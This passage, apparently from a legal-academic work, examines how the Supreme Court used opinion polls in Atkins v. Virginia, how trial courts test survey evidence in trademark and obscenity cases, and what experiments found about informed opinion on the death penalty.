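He then wrote that these factors were "by no means dispositive", but that their agreement with the legislative evidence lent further support to the finding of a consensus "among those who have addressed the issue". For this method he cited *Thompson v. Oklahoma*, which he described as considering the views of professional organizations and other nations. That precedent supported much of the footnote but not its use of polls.

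In a 2003 master's thesis also titled *Evolving Standards of Decency*, Bryan Harris examined what the justices in *Atkins* meant by public opinion. He distinguished five common meanings, including the sum of individual opinions, the views of elites, and the clash of organized groups, and found that the Court moved between them inconsistently. In footnote 21, for example, Stevens cited both the position of a psychologists' association and the results of telephone polls. The two may agree, but they are evidence of different things, and Stevens did not say how much weight each deserved.

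The polls probably had very little effect on the result. Even Rehnquist, who attacked them at length, wrote that the majority had struck down the punishment "primarily because 18 States" had recently passed laws against it. When Stevens turned to the justices' independent judgment, he discussed retribution, deterrence and the risk of wrongful execution, and did not mention polls again.

The three polls that O'Connor found insufficient in *Penry* in 1989 were all on the list that Stevens cited in 2002. Six entries on that list date from before the *Penry* decision, and in those six between 66 and 82 percent opposed the executions, so anyone who thought polls decisive would have ruled for Penry. The later results are no higher overall. In Texas, opposition was 73 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in a survey of March 2001, though the wording of the earlier question is unknown. The polls therefore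 show no growth in opposition between the two cases, while the number of death-penalty states with an exemption rose from two to 18.

Twenty states still allowed these executions in 2002, and the listed polls measured public opinion in several of them, which the statutes could not do. In California, 74 percent disagreed in 1997 that defendants with intellectual disability should get the death penalty for capital crimes. In Oklahoma, 83.5 percent opposed executing them in 1999, and in Louisiana, 68 percent did in 2001. Louisiana and Texas were also two of the five states that had executed someone with a known IQ under 70 since *Penry*. It would be hard to argue that these states had no exemption because most of their citizens did not want one. Stevens did not use this point, although it was the strongest support the polls could have given him.

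### Whether polls are the right kind of evidence

In his dissent, Rehnquist made two independent arguments against the polls. He argued that polls are the wrong kind of evidence, however well conducted, and that even if polls were acceptable evidence, these particular ones were unreliable.

Rehnquist first cited precedent on what kind of evidence counts: *Penry*, where the majority had declined to act on public feeling that was not yet reflected in statutes, and the *Stanford* plurality. He thought polls deserved no weight when the elected representatives of a state's people "have not deemed them persuasive enough to prompt legislative action". He wrote that relying on them anyway meant forbidding a punishment by judicial decree at the request of private organizations "speaking only for themselves". That complaint fits the psychologists and the churches better than the polls, since a poll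 is meant to find out what people outside the organization think.

There are good reasons for his preference. Legislators who vote for an exemption have to defend it to voters and live with its effects, and they usually hear from prosecutors and victims' families before voting. Someone who answers a pollster has no such responsibility and may never have thought about the subject, which is why Justice Thurgood Marshall had argued in *Furman* that uninformed opinion deserves little weight. Polls are also poor at measuring how much people care. A Louisianan who opposed these executions may still have voted entirely on taxes and schools, and a legislator who noticed this could leave the law unchanged without losing that person's vote.

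But Rehnquist's own explanation of why statutes come first counts against excluding polls completely. If statutes matter because legislatures respond to the people's moral values, then polls that ask people about those values are also relevant, though they may be weaker evidence. To exclude polls completely, he needed to argue instead that an enacted law counts because of the authority behind it, whether or not it reflects what citizens believe.

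Scalia counted only the agreement of states as evidence of a consensus, so he agreed with Rehnquist that polls were irrelevant. He awarded the majority's footnote citing them the "Prize for the Court's Most Feeble Effort" to fabricate a consensus. The only source in the footnote he discussed in detail was the brief from the Catholic bishops, whose views on crime he thought unrepresentative "even of the views of Catholics". This is a fair criticism of relying on bishops, but it is no reason to reject polls, because a properly drawn sample is the usual way to avoid relying on unrepresentative spokesmen.

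His position is also in some tension with *Stanford*, where he told reformers to take their arguments about the immaturity of teenagers to "the citizenry of the United States" rather than the justices, because it was the citizens "who must be persuaded". A reformer who took this advice might reasonably use a poll to show that the citizens had been persuaded. Scalia's answer in the same opinion was that a permanent prohibition needs a clear and enduring consensus. A single poll cannot show that, but a long series can come closer. The surveys in *Atkins* ran from 1986 to 2001, and in every entry that recorded both sides, opponents of these executions outnumbered supporters.

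Amar and Amar offer the most direct defense of polls, based on the words of the Amendment. They ask why a court that looks at current practice to decide whether a punishment is "unusual" should not look at current feeling to decide whether it is "cruel". Statutes and executions are evidence of practice, and polls would be one plausible source of evidence of feeling, which a tally of states cannot supply. The argument would be stronger if pollsters had asked about cruelty. In the questions whose wording survives, they asked whether people favored or opposed such executions, whether the practice was "all right" or "appropriate", or whether a state should ban it. A person can oppose an execution for reasons that have little to do with cruelty, such as the danger that a suspect with an intellectual disability will confess falsely.

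Amar and Amar also answer the complaint that judges should leave public opinion to legislators. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court had narrowed Congress's power to declare rights that bind the states. They think that, after this ruling, Congress probably could not have used the polls or the new state laws as grounds for exempting people with intellectual disability from the death penalty nationwide. The *Atkins* dissenters had supported the ruling, so Amar and Amar find their appeal to legislators hollow. This is a good reply to anyone who wanted elected officials to make a national decision. It is a weaker reply to Rehnquist, who was content for each state to decide for itself, because nothing in *Boerne* stopped the Virginia legislature from passing an exemption.

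### What the polls asked

Rehnquist then accused the majority of giving the polls "blind-faith credence". He reprinted the list as an appendix to his dissent, so it is now easy to check. Stevens had mentioned about 20 polls and Rehnquist 27. Rehnquist's figure counts each entry separately, including two questions from the same Peter Hart Research survey. The polls covered the whole country and 15 states other than Virginia, all of which had the death penalty.

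Opposition to these executions, or support for a ban, ranged from 56 percent to 83.5 percent. The table gives eight of the results.

| Survey | What respondents had to decide | Against execution, or for a ban | For execution, or against a ban | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrance Group, national, March 1993 | Whether death should "never" be the penalty, or nothing is wrong with it "depending on the circumstances" | 56% | 32% | 11% unsure |
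| New Mexico, December 1990 | Support or oppose (asked only of people who supported the death penalty) | 57.1% | 10.5% | 26.2% depends, 6.1% don't know |
| Hart, national, December 1999 | Favor or oppose a proposal to prohibit it | 58% | 26% | 12% mixed or neutral, 4% not sure |
| *Charlotte Observer* and WMTV, the Carolinas, September 2000 | Whether the two states should ban it | 64% | 21% | 14% not sure |
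| Field, California, December 1989 | Whether it is "all right", after hearing the case for "never" and for "depending on the circumstances" | 64.8% | 25.7% | 9.5% no opinion |
| Hart, national, December 1999 | Whether, as a juror, the defendant's disability would make them less likely to support death | 72% less likely | 19% no difference | 9% not sure |
| *Newsweek*, national, November 1995 | Favor or oppose | 83% | 9% | 8% don't know or refused |
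| Oklahoma, July 1999 | Whether such people should not be executed, or should face the death penalty "like anyone else" | 83.5% | 10.8% | 5.7% depends |

Atkins's lawyers wanted a complete ban on death sentences for people with intellectual disabilities. The alternative was the rule from *Penry*, which required that jurors be free to treat the disability as a reason for mercy but still let them choose death. To support Atkins, a poll had to distinguish people who wanted a ban from people who were satisfied with the *Penry* rule, and most of these polls did not.

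Rehnquist observed that the pollsters had mostly asked blunt questions, such as whether murderers with intellectual disability "should or should not receive the death penalty", and that the answers would not reveal whether a respondent might accept the penalty in rare cases. A person who thinks such executions are usually wrong but would make an exception for a calculating serial killer will probably answer "should not". That answer appears to support the ban on all such executions that Atkins sought, even though the person's considered view is closer to Virginia's position.

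The two Hart questions, which come from one survey, show how much this can matter. In one, 72 percent of respondents said that as jurors they would be less likely to support death for a defendant who had an intellectual disability "or [was] otherwise mentally impaired in a serious way" (47 percent much less likely, 25 percent somewhat less). In the other, 58 percent favored prohibiting the death penalty for these defendants. The 72 percent is no evidence against the old rule, since *Penry* already allowed jurors to weigh a disability against a death sentence. Two 1995 surveys, one in Texas and one national, also asked only whether the disability would make people more likely to oppose the death penalty.

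Six of the 27 questions come closest to the rule Atkins wanted, because the pollster either proposed a ban or offered the option that the penalty should "never" apply. They are the Tarrance, Field, Carolinas and Hart questions in the table, one from Arkansas in 1992 (61 percent) and one from Missouri in 1993 (61.3 percent). Their results range from 56 to 64.8 percent, with a median of about 61. In fifteen others, pollsters asked more generally whether people favored or opposed the penalty for such defendants, and the median was 71 percent. The questions closest to the legal issue produced some of the smaller majorities, though the wording may not explain the whole gap because the surveys come from different places and years.

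In three surveys in Rehnquist's own appendix, the Field survey in California and the Missouri and Tarrance surveys, one of the two views read to respondents was that the penalty could be acceptable "depending on the circumstances", and majorities still rejected it. Rehnquist overlooked this when he wrote that the questions did not appear designed to find out whether people would accept the penalty in rare cases. The Tarrance question is the clearest of the three because the interviewer ended by asking which of the two views came closest to the respondent's own. The California and Missouri interviewers ended with a simpler question about whether the penalty was all right.

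Even the Tarrance wording slightly favored Atkins. To choose the case-by-case view, a respondent had to agree that there is "nothing wrong" with imposing death on people with intellectual disability, depending on the circumstances. Someone who found every such execution troubling but would not forbid them all might well have avoided that option. With this wording, 56 percent of Americans wanted a ban without exceptions and 32 percent preferred to let the circumstances decide. Among those who picked a side, 64 percent wanted the ban, a clear majority and close to the 60 percent of states that forbade the practice in 2002. It is doubtful that this amounts to the "widespread consensus" Stevens described, since about a third of the public agreed with the law he was striking down.

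The evidence for Stevens's remark about people who support the death penalty is stronger than one might expect, but it comes from very few surveys. In New Mexico, interviewers asked only supporters, and 57.1 percent of them opposed these executions. That result looks weak next to the 82 or 83 percent in other places because the respondents there included people who were against every execution. The Texas poll in *Penry* supports the remark more strongly. But 26.2 percent of the New Mexico supporters, the largest share in any of the surveys, answered that it depends, so they did not want a rule without exceptions. Only five of the 27 entries record such an answer, with shares from 4 percent upward, and nobody can tell how many people in the other surveys would have given it if they could.

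### Whom the respondents had in mind

The pollsters also described the defendants very differently. The two 1995 surveys asked about a murderer with a "severe" disability. Few such people reach death row. O'Connor had noted in *Penry* that most offenders with intellectual disability who face sentencing have a mild form, and that the insanity defense would probably protect anyone with a severe one. Atkins's own psychologist had called his disability mild. A respondent who pictured someone unable to speak or dress himself was judging a person whom no court was likely to sentence to death.

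The Oklahoma pollsters mentioned people with a mental age between five and ten, and got the highest opposition on the list. The expert's estimate for Penry falls in that range. Two Virginia judges who had voted to spare Atkins put his mental age between nine and twelve, which only partly overlaps that range. A national Harris poll of 1988 asked about murderers with "a mental age of less than 18", but a California decision cited by O'Connor put the average adult's mental age at about 16 years and 8 months. Read literally, the poll showed that 71 percent of Americans opposed executing a murderer of ordinary intelligence. Respondents were surely reacting instead to the word "retarded", which the pollster had put in parentheses right after the number, and each of them had to decide what it covered.

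Three entries, for the Florida, Georgia and Texas polls from *Penry*, give no question wording. The brief took these polls from newspaper stories. Its appendix also leaves out some of what O'Connor had reported about them, such as the 12 percent of Floridians who favored executing people with intellectual disabilities and the 86 percent of Texans who supported the death penalty in general.

Rehnquist complained that none of the 27 entries identified the population surveyed or the sampling method, or explained why the surveys were commissioned. Amnesty International, which campaigns against the death penalty, was behind the Florida poll, and the state's Indigent Defense System, which represents poor defendants, commissioned the Oklahoma survey. Others came from organizations with no obvious stake in the matter, such as *Newsweek*, the Field poll in California and Quinnipiac University in Connecticut,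 so sponsor bias cannot explain their results of 83, 74 and 77 percent. The choice of polls is more worrying, because lawyers on one side compiled the list and a reader cannot tell whether they left any out. Still, neither dissenter produced a survey with the opposite result, and Virginia had the support of several state attorneys general who could have looked for one.

Rehnquist proposed that anyone who wants to rely on a survey should offer it at trial, where the other side can question its sponsors. The rule is sensible, but he applied it inconsistently. The estimate he cited of how many death row prisoners had an intellectual disability came from the same *New York Times* article that Stevens had cited for the polls, and nobody had cross-examined the experts behind that estimate either. Appellate judges routinely take facts about society from briefs and the press, so requiring a trial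 only for polls would need some explanation of what makes polls different.

His criticism is therefore strong against using this list to establish a precise level of opposition, because the figure varies by more than 25 points with the place, the date and the wording. It is weaker against the much better supported conclusion that most Americans did not favor these executions. If most had favored them, more than twenty surveys by different organizations over fifteen years would all have had to be wrong in the same way.

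### Polls in later cases

Kennedy joined Scalia's rejection of polls in 1989, then joined Stevens's opinion, including footnote 21, in 2002. He wrote the next important majority opinions on the subject and did not use polls in them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), a prisoner who had killed at 17 argued that the reasoning of *Atkins* should protect him too, and Kennedy agreed. When Kennedy described the evidence of consensus in *Atkins*, he mentioned legislation and state practice but not the surveys.

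In his *Roper* dissent, Scalia extended Rehnquist's criticism of opinion polls to social science in general. The majority had cited scientific and sociological studies of adolescents, and Scalia objected that nobody had tested them at a trial. To show what can go wrong, he quoted Rehnquist's passage from *Atkins* on how sampling, questions and statistical analysis can distort a survey.

The majorities in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, *Graham* and *Hall v. Florida* (2014) did not rely on polls to establish a consensus either. The majority in *Kennedy* explained *Atkins* by the offender's "diminished personal responsibility", a moral reason that needs no survey. *Hall* concerned a Florida rule that stopped prisoners with an IQ score above 70 from presenting further evidence of intellectual disability. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, consulted state laws and the views of medical experts.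 Justice Alito objected in dissent that the standards that count are those of the American people, not those of professional associations, but he cited no poll of what Americans thought.

The Court continued to use other kinds of evidence from footnote 21. The majorities in *Roper* and *Graham* looked to foreign practice for confirmation, and professional opinion was central in *Hall*. The Court did not explain in any of these opinions why it stopped citing polls. One plausible reason is that polls are hard to cite selectively. If 73 percent opposition in Texas is evidence against executing people with intellectual disability, then 86 percent support for the death penalty in the same survey is evidence in its favor, and the *Gregg* justices had already cited polls in that way. Raeker-Jordan argues that the personal views of the justices on both sides shaped their reasoning in *Atkins*, and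 Harris concludes that justices cite public opinion when it helps them. The later silence about polls is consistent with such selective use, but also with the Court having quietly accepted Rehnquist's criticism.

Polls did return in Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), a case about a drug used in lethal injections. Breyer argued that the death penalty itself was probably unconstitutional. He described how rare executions had become and said this perhaps reflected most Americans' preference for life without parole when asked to choose between the two. Poll results depend heavily on whether that choice is offered. Raeker-Jordan cites Death Penalty Information Center figures that show about 64 percent support for the death penalty in 2003, but an almost even split when life without parole was the alternative.

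## How trial courts test survey evidence

Rehnquist wanted anyone who relies on a poll to offer it at trial, where the other side can cross-examine its sponsors. Lawyers in American trial courts regularly offer surveys in disputes over brand names, advertising, wages and discrimination, and sometimes to show that local feeling against a defendant is too strong for a fair trial. The judge first decides whether the survey is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear about it. If it is, the jurors (or the judge, in a trial without a jury) decide how much weight it deserves.

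Judges once doubted whether to admit surveys at all. Into the 1960s, critics objected that a sample is only part of the public, and that survey answers are hearsay, statements by people who are not in court to answer questions. Federal Rule of Evidence 703 settled both objections in the federal courts by letting experts use the kind of data that others in their field reasonably rely on. Judges can now focus on whether the researchers used sound methods.

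The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (1994), a handbook for judges, already had a chapter on surveys. The fourth edition's version of that chapter, *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), explains what a judge should check and why a court might prefer a survey to ordinary witnesses. A party picks its own witnesses, discusses the case with them beforehand and need not say how it chose them, whereas a survey expert has to explain how she chose the respondents and asks them all the same questions. When a party could have paid for a survey but presented none, some judges have inferred that a proper one would have hurt its case.

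### Finding the right people

A survey expert must first define the population, the group whose views matter to the legal question. In a trademark case, this may be everyone who buys or might buy a type of product. When a defendant asks to move a trial because of local hostility, it is everyone in the community who could serve on the jury.

Questioning the wrong people can ruin an otherwise competent survey. In one case, researchers studying how well buyers recognized a running shoe's design questioned spectators and participants at running events. Diamond and colleagues explain that these people probably knew far more about shoe designs than the average buyer, so the survey would have exaggerated buyers' recognition by an amount nobody could estimate. In another case, about software that police departments use to handle digital evidence, the respondents used photographs in their police work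 but had no influence on what software their departments bought.

The researcher then has to sample the population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This lets the researcher estimate the views of the whole population and calculate how far off the estimate may be by chance. Many researchers now use cheaper online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for payment. A company can match its panel to the population by age, sex or income, but people who join may still differ from everyone else in unmeasured ways.

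Even a perfectly random selection can produce an unrepresentative sample when some of the people selected do not answer. In recent American political polls, Republicans seem to have been less willing than Democrats to take part. Researchers often correct for such gaps by weighting. If men are half the population but only 40 percent of the sample, each man's answers count for more. But if the Republicans who answered are not typical of Republicans, weighting only makes their unusual answers count more.

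### What the margin of error covers

For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the range around a survey result is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 people oppose a practice, so p is 0.55. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.45 and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002475, and the square root of that is about 0.0157. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.031, so the result is 55 percent, plus or minus about 3 points, or roughly 52 to 58 percent. If researchers repeated the survey many times and calculated the range each time, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true share.

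The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the population, so a sample of a thousand people gives about the same precision for a large city as for the whole United States. The expert needs to adjust for population size only when the sample exceeds about 5 percent of the population. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents.

The margin-of-error formula measures only the error that comes from chance in who is selected. It is a guide to a poll's accuracy only if the researcher selected people at random and their answers mean what they appear to mean. Someone who put the same question to 1,000 visitors to a campaign group's website could enter the numbers and get the same margin of 3 points, even though the result might be 30 points away from national opinion.

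A larger sample does not correct bad wording. In an experiment that Diamond and colleagues cite, researchers asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When respondents chose from a list of five answers, 62 percent picked "to think for themselves", but when respondents had to supply their own answer, only 5 percent gave that one. A large enough sample could bring the margin of error for both figures below one point without closing the 57-point gap between them.

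### Questions, guesses and comparisons

Survey writers can miss ambiguities in their own questions. Researchers once asked people how many days a week they had butter, and some respondents wondered whether margarine counted. When the researchers added "not including margarine", reported butter use dropped dramatically. After a hotel walkway collapsed in Missouri, lawyers who wanted to move a damages trial offered a survey that asked whether the defendants "should be punished" in the "compensatory damage trials". The court rejected it, partly because non-lawyers were unlikely to know what compensatory damages are. A pretest on a few dozen people can catch such problems.

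Other questions push respondents toward an answer. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, and across several studies this inflated agreement by about 10 percent. In a dispute over a shampoo commercial, the survey asked how many different brands each woman in a test had tried, and offered the choices one, two, three, four, and five or more. Four of the five choices were above one, which hinted that the right answer was also above one, and 95 percent of those who answered chose two or more.

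Some respondents have no opinion but will give one to oblige the interviewer. Offering "don't know" as an answer commonly increases the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percent. The balance among the other answers usually changes little, but an answer can still lose its majority. If 60 percent of those with an opinion oppose a practice and a quarter of the public has no opinion, only 45 percent of the public opposes it. Some people with real views will also choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of answering. Diamond and colleagues therefore recommend offering the option when many people lack a formed opinion or the knowledge to reach one, and consider leaving it out when most people have made up their minds.

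When lawyers want to prove that something caused a belief, the expert also needs a control group. Suppose 40 percent of people who see a commercial express a false belief about a painkiller afterward. Some may have held it already, and others may be guessing. The expert therefore randomly assigns other respondents to watch the same commercial without the disputed claim. If 8 percent of them give the same answer, the claim accounts for the remaining 32 points, within sampling error.

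### Disclosure and sponsorship

The party that offers a survey should describe the population, how the researchers drew the sample, how many people responded, whether they answered attentively and honestly, and what might have biased the results. The other side and the judge can then check the work. In a case between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, an expert reported that 43 percent of respondents thought a commercial portrayed Tropicana's juice as freshly squeezed. The judge read the answers respondents gave in their own words and counted no more than 15 percent.

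A survey can be useful evidence even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. Surveys commissioned for a lawsuit are more likely to favor whoever paid for them, but they are also more likely to address the legal question, which surveys done in the ordinary course of business often miss. Diamond and colleagues accept that lawyers may help choose the questions, since an expert could otherwise ask about the wrong issue, but want them kept away from the interviews and the counting. Ideally, neither the interviewers nor the respondents know who the sponsor is. People who learn that the National Rifle Association is paying for a survey on gun control can easily guess which answers it would like.

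By these standards, the appendix to the *Atkins* brief was incomplete, and nobody could have fixed it on appeal. The checks establish what respondents think, but lawyers use the answers to prove quite different things.

### Measuring confusion and measuring morals

In a trademark case, the survey measures a fact about consumers, such as whether buyers think that a toothpaste named Goldgate comes from the makers of Colgate. A control group protects such a survey against many faults. In *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals* (2009), 51.9 percent of the test group and 26.5 percent of the control group appeared confused, and the court counted only the difference of 25.4 points. A leading question would have pushed both groups toward a confused answer, so the subtraction would have removed most of its effect. For the same reason, trademark lawyers can usually rely on online panels. A slightly unusual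 sample may still react to a brand name as other people do.

A poll of moral opinion measures what share of the public holds a view, and it normally has no control group whose result can be subtracted. Any bias from the wording or the sample therefore stays in the result. These polls need better samples and more careful questions than the trademark surveys that courts see most often.

American trial courts have had to deal with opinion polls on moral standards mainly in obscenity cases. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect material that meets three conditions. The average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would have to find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, roughly a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex. The work must also show, "in a patently offensive way", sexual conduct defined by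 law, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Prosecutors do not have to prove the community's standards separately; they can show jurors the material and let them judge it. Defendants may offer expert evidence, and a poll is an obvious choice because jurors are supposed to apply the community's standards, not their own. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that a juror can only try to determine "the collective view of the community, as best as it can be done". The Court also had to decide who belongs to the community, much as a pollster has to define a population, and it excluded children.

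A community standard may not be a matter of fact. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a trial judge to refuse to ask prospective jurors how they understood community standards, and compared such questions to asking for a description of "reasonableness". Jurors deciding whether a driver was reasonable judge how the driver should have behaved, not how many drivers speed. Yet the Court also approved an instruction that the standards depend on what the community as a whole in fact accepts. A poll is plainly relevant under that test, but if the standard works like reasonableness, a poll could inform the jurors without giving them the answer.

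### Three polls in obscenity cases

In *Commonwealth v. Trainor* (1978), a case before the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the defendants had surveyed 200 adults in Boston, half of them women. Recruiters telephoned people in the evening and offered them $10 to come to a downtown office and talk about an undisclosed subject. Interviewers asked whether they would "personally be willing" to have films or magazines showing various sexual acts sold or shown in residential neighborhoods, business areas, adult entertainment districts, places that excluded minors, or clearly marked places. They also showed each person two magazines, one of them from the indictment, and asked whether the person would be willing to allow their sale.

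The judges held that a properly conducted poll is admissible in an obscenity case and is sometimes the best evidence available. But they agreed with the trial judge that this poll was not properly conducted. The defendants had not shown that people who would come downtown for $10 were typical of Boston. Their expert put the margin of error at 6 to 10 percent, about what the standard formula gives for samples of 100 to 200, but that margin could not account for the people who had declined to come.

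The judges were more concerned that the questions did not match the legal test. The defendants wanted to show that the material was not patently offensive, but they had asked whether people would allow others to see it. The judges pointed out that many people might not object to others seeing material that they themselves find patently offensive. This seems right, and showing respondents the actual magazine did not solve the problem, because the interviewers still asked only about its sale.

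Seven years later, judges in another state viewed a survey more favorably. Prosecutors in Indianapolis had charged George Saliba with showing an obscene film in his adult bookstore. Pollster Roderick Bell had interviewers telephone 500 adults in the county at randomly generated numbers. They asked whether it is acceptable "for the average adult to see any depiction of actual or pretended sexual activities" that he or she wants to see. In other questions, they asked whether it was now "all right or not all right in the state of Indiana" for adults to buy such magazines or attend such films. They explained only at the end that "sexual activities" meant intercourse "including all kinds of sexual variation", and asked whether respondents had understood it that way. Ninety-one percent said they had.

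The trial judge excluded the poll, mainly because the definition came last. The prosecution's expert, who had looked at the poll over a lunch break, testified that the method could have produced 30 percent "pseudo-opinion", meaning answers from people who have no real view. A later opinion in *Saliba v. State* gives the figure as 80 percent. The concern was reasonable, since no question offered "don't know" as an answer.

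In *Saliba v. State* (1985), the Court of Appeals of Indiana ordered a new trial. It held that the public's general opinion is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the public's opinion of a particular film. It also held that a poll does not become inadmissible merely because the pollster could have asked better questions, following *Carlock v. State* (1980), in which a Texas court had ruled the same way on another of Bell's polls. The court added that the jury should have heard both experts because their dispute affected only the poll's weight.

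Judge Patrick Sullivan agreed with the result but feared that, under his colleagues' rule, an expert could get any poll admitted by testifying that his own methods were adequate. Bell's questions support Sullivan's caution. A person who says that buying a magazine is "all right" in Indiana might mean that it is legal, that most people there accept it, or that it is not morally wrong, and the answers do not show which.

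The third poll came from northern Virginia, where Dennis and Barbara Pryba owned companies that ran nine video stores and three bookstores. Federal prosecutors charged the couple over four videotapes and nine magazines, many of them about bondage and physical abuse. A psychologist at Duke University designed a telephone poll for the defense. Interviewers told respondents that adult materials include "close-up, graphic depictions" of intercourse, bondage, group sex and other activities. They then asked whether the portrayal of "nudity and sex" had become more acceptable in recent years, whether adults who want such material should be able to obtain it, and whether they themselves should be able to buy or rent it.

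In *United States v. Pryba* (1988), Judge Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia excluded a poll because he thought it measured whether people wanted to repeal the obscenity laws. A relevant poll, he wrote, has to ask about the charged materials or works "clearly akin" to them, and the word "bondage" did not adequately describe what these magazines showed. He also feared that the poll would distract the jurors, and objected that prosecutors could not cross-examine the respondents about what they had understood. By itself, that last objection would exclude almost every survey, since normally only the expert testifies.

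In *United States v. Pryba* (1990), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit adopted his reasoning, writing that asking people by telephone whether nudity offends them is "a far cry" from showing them the materials. This was unfair to the pollster, whose interviewers had described much more than nudity and had not asked whether anything offended people. But the verdicts support the court's underlying point. The jurors convicted on all four tapes and six of the nine magazines, acquitted on one magazine and could not agree on the other two. Answers to a general question about "nudity and sex" could not have distinguished one magazine from another.

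The Prybas also offered testimony from a sociologist, Joseph Scott, who had spent eight days visiting bookstores and video shops and talking to their staff and customers. He concluded that the average adult in the area accepted materials like these. The study drew on the wrong population, and Ellis compared it to an unscientific poll of people who sell and buy pornography. It also lacked independence, because an employee of Dennis Pryba had helped to pick the shops and had driven Scott to them. However, a North Carolina appeals court had ruled in 1987 that a judge should have admitted a similar study by Scott.

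### Why a general question may not be enough

Courts raise the same objection in most of their rulings against polls. In *Flynt v. State* (1980), a Georgia court reasoned that even if 76% of people said depictions of sex had become more acceptable, this would not show that they found the material at issue acceptable. People may welcome a change in standards and still think a particular magazine goes too far.

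The Indiana judges reasonably replied that evidence can be relevant without being conclusive, and that jurors who hear nothing about their neighbors' views will probably fall back on their own. But the polls that defendants offered were informative mainly when respondents opposed sexual films, which did not help the defense. People who think no adult should see any sexual film will very likely find the one on trial offensive, but so may people who would let adults see what they like, which was the problem in *Trainor*.

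The federal judges in *Pryba* drew a related distinction between what a community accepts and what it merely tolerates. The distinction is useful because people put up with things they could forbid, and a pollster who asks only whether something should be allowed will count them as approving of it. The judges observed that Washington had over 350 murders in 1989, and that it would be a misuse of the word to say that its citizens tolerated them. This is a poor example, because people who cannot stop a crime have not chosen to put up with it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2009) quoted the passage two decades later.

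Pollsters can respond by writing better questions. *1989 pornography community standards* (1989) describes surveys in Hawaii, commissioned in 1985 for use in court, in which researchers changed several questions to follow the wording of state law more closely. Pollsters could also show respondents the material itself, which can change the answers, though not always in the direction Ellis seems to have expected. When researchers let people watch films from an obscenity prosecution, fewer of them thought after the viewing than before that the films appealed to a shameful, morbid or unhealthy interest in sex. But showing the material can make the sample less representative. Many people will answer a few questions by telephone, while those who agree to watch a pornographic film for a researcher are probably more relaxed about pornography than those who refuse.

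The objection to general questions has less force when a court is ruling on a whole class of cases. In *Atkins*, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state may execute anyone with an intellectual disability, so a general question was closer to the legal issue than a question about one prisoner. Asking about a ban, which was a mistake in the obscenity polls, was also nearly right in this case. But respondents in the *Atkins* polls, like the Virginians surveyed by telephone, still had to judge from a short description.

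## Experiments on whether informed people answer differently

Justice Thurgood Marshall thought that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty for their poll answers to decide whether it was constitutional. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall (1972) voted to strike it down because he found it excessive and because he believed that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". On this view, a court should consider informed opinion, meaning what people think after learning the relevant facts. An ordinary poll can't measure that, but researchers can teach people the facts and then ask them again.

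The facts Marshall had in mind were largely about deterrence. He relied on Thorsten Sellin, a criminologist who had compared similar states with and without the death penalty and found no link between the penalty and their murder rates. But murder rates are irrelevant to someone who thinks a murderer deserves to die. Marshall knew this, and he refused to accept retribution for its own sake as a proper aim of punishment, calling the Eighth Amendment "our insulation from our baser selves". The citizen he imagined therefore knows more than real citizens do and lacks a motive that many of them have.

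Researchers drew three testable predictions from the opinion: most people know little about the death penalty, people who learn more about it turn against it, and supporters who want retribution do not change their minds.

The states' quick return to the death penalty after *Furman* challenged Marshall's view of the public. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), he conceded that the new laws had a significant bearing on what Americans found morally acceptable, but he would not treat them as conclusive because he thought the public was still uninformed. That is a fair objection to a poll, but it is weaker against a statute, because legislators had just had four years and a strong reason to study the subject. Marshall also repeated his separate argument that an excessive punishment was invalid "even though popular sentiment may favor" it.

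### What people thought after learning more

In *Gregg*, Marshall cited an experiment that Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar had published that year. They questioned residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, before and after giving them essays to read. One group read about practical matters such as deterrence, another about what happens at an execution, a third about both, and a control group about an unrelated subject. Support for the death penalty fell among people who read the practical material, while the account of executions made little difference on its own. People who wanted retribution were less likely to change their views. Marshall wrote that the study confirmed what he had said about the American people. That was too strong, because although the design was good, one college town doesn't represent the country, and the participants gave their second answers soon after reading.

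In 1983, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross published a survey of 500 northern Californians. Many respondents did not know basic facts about the death penalty, as Marshall had predicted. But most supporters said they would want it even if it deterred murder no better than life imprisonment. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. It suggests, though, that many supporters cited deterrence but did not base their support on it.

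The criminologist Robert Bohm taught university courses on the death penalty, so he could give people far more information than an essay holds. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, found at least qualified support for all three predictions. A later course met twice a week for six weeks, for three and a half hours each time, and its students read Bohm's textbook *Deathquest II*. Supporters of the death penalty were somewhat less informed than opponents, and students who learned more tended to move in the direction Marshall expected.

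But when Bohm and two colleagues questioned former students two to three years after a course, the students' opinions had gone most of the way back to where they started. The students may have forgotten the facts, in which case Marshall could say that they were no longer informed, or they may have remembered the facts and returned to their older convictions anyway. A judge who wanted to know what informed Americans think would have to choose, without guidance from *Furman*, between the answers students gave at the end of the semester and those they gave years later.

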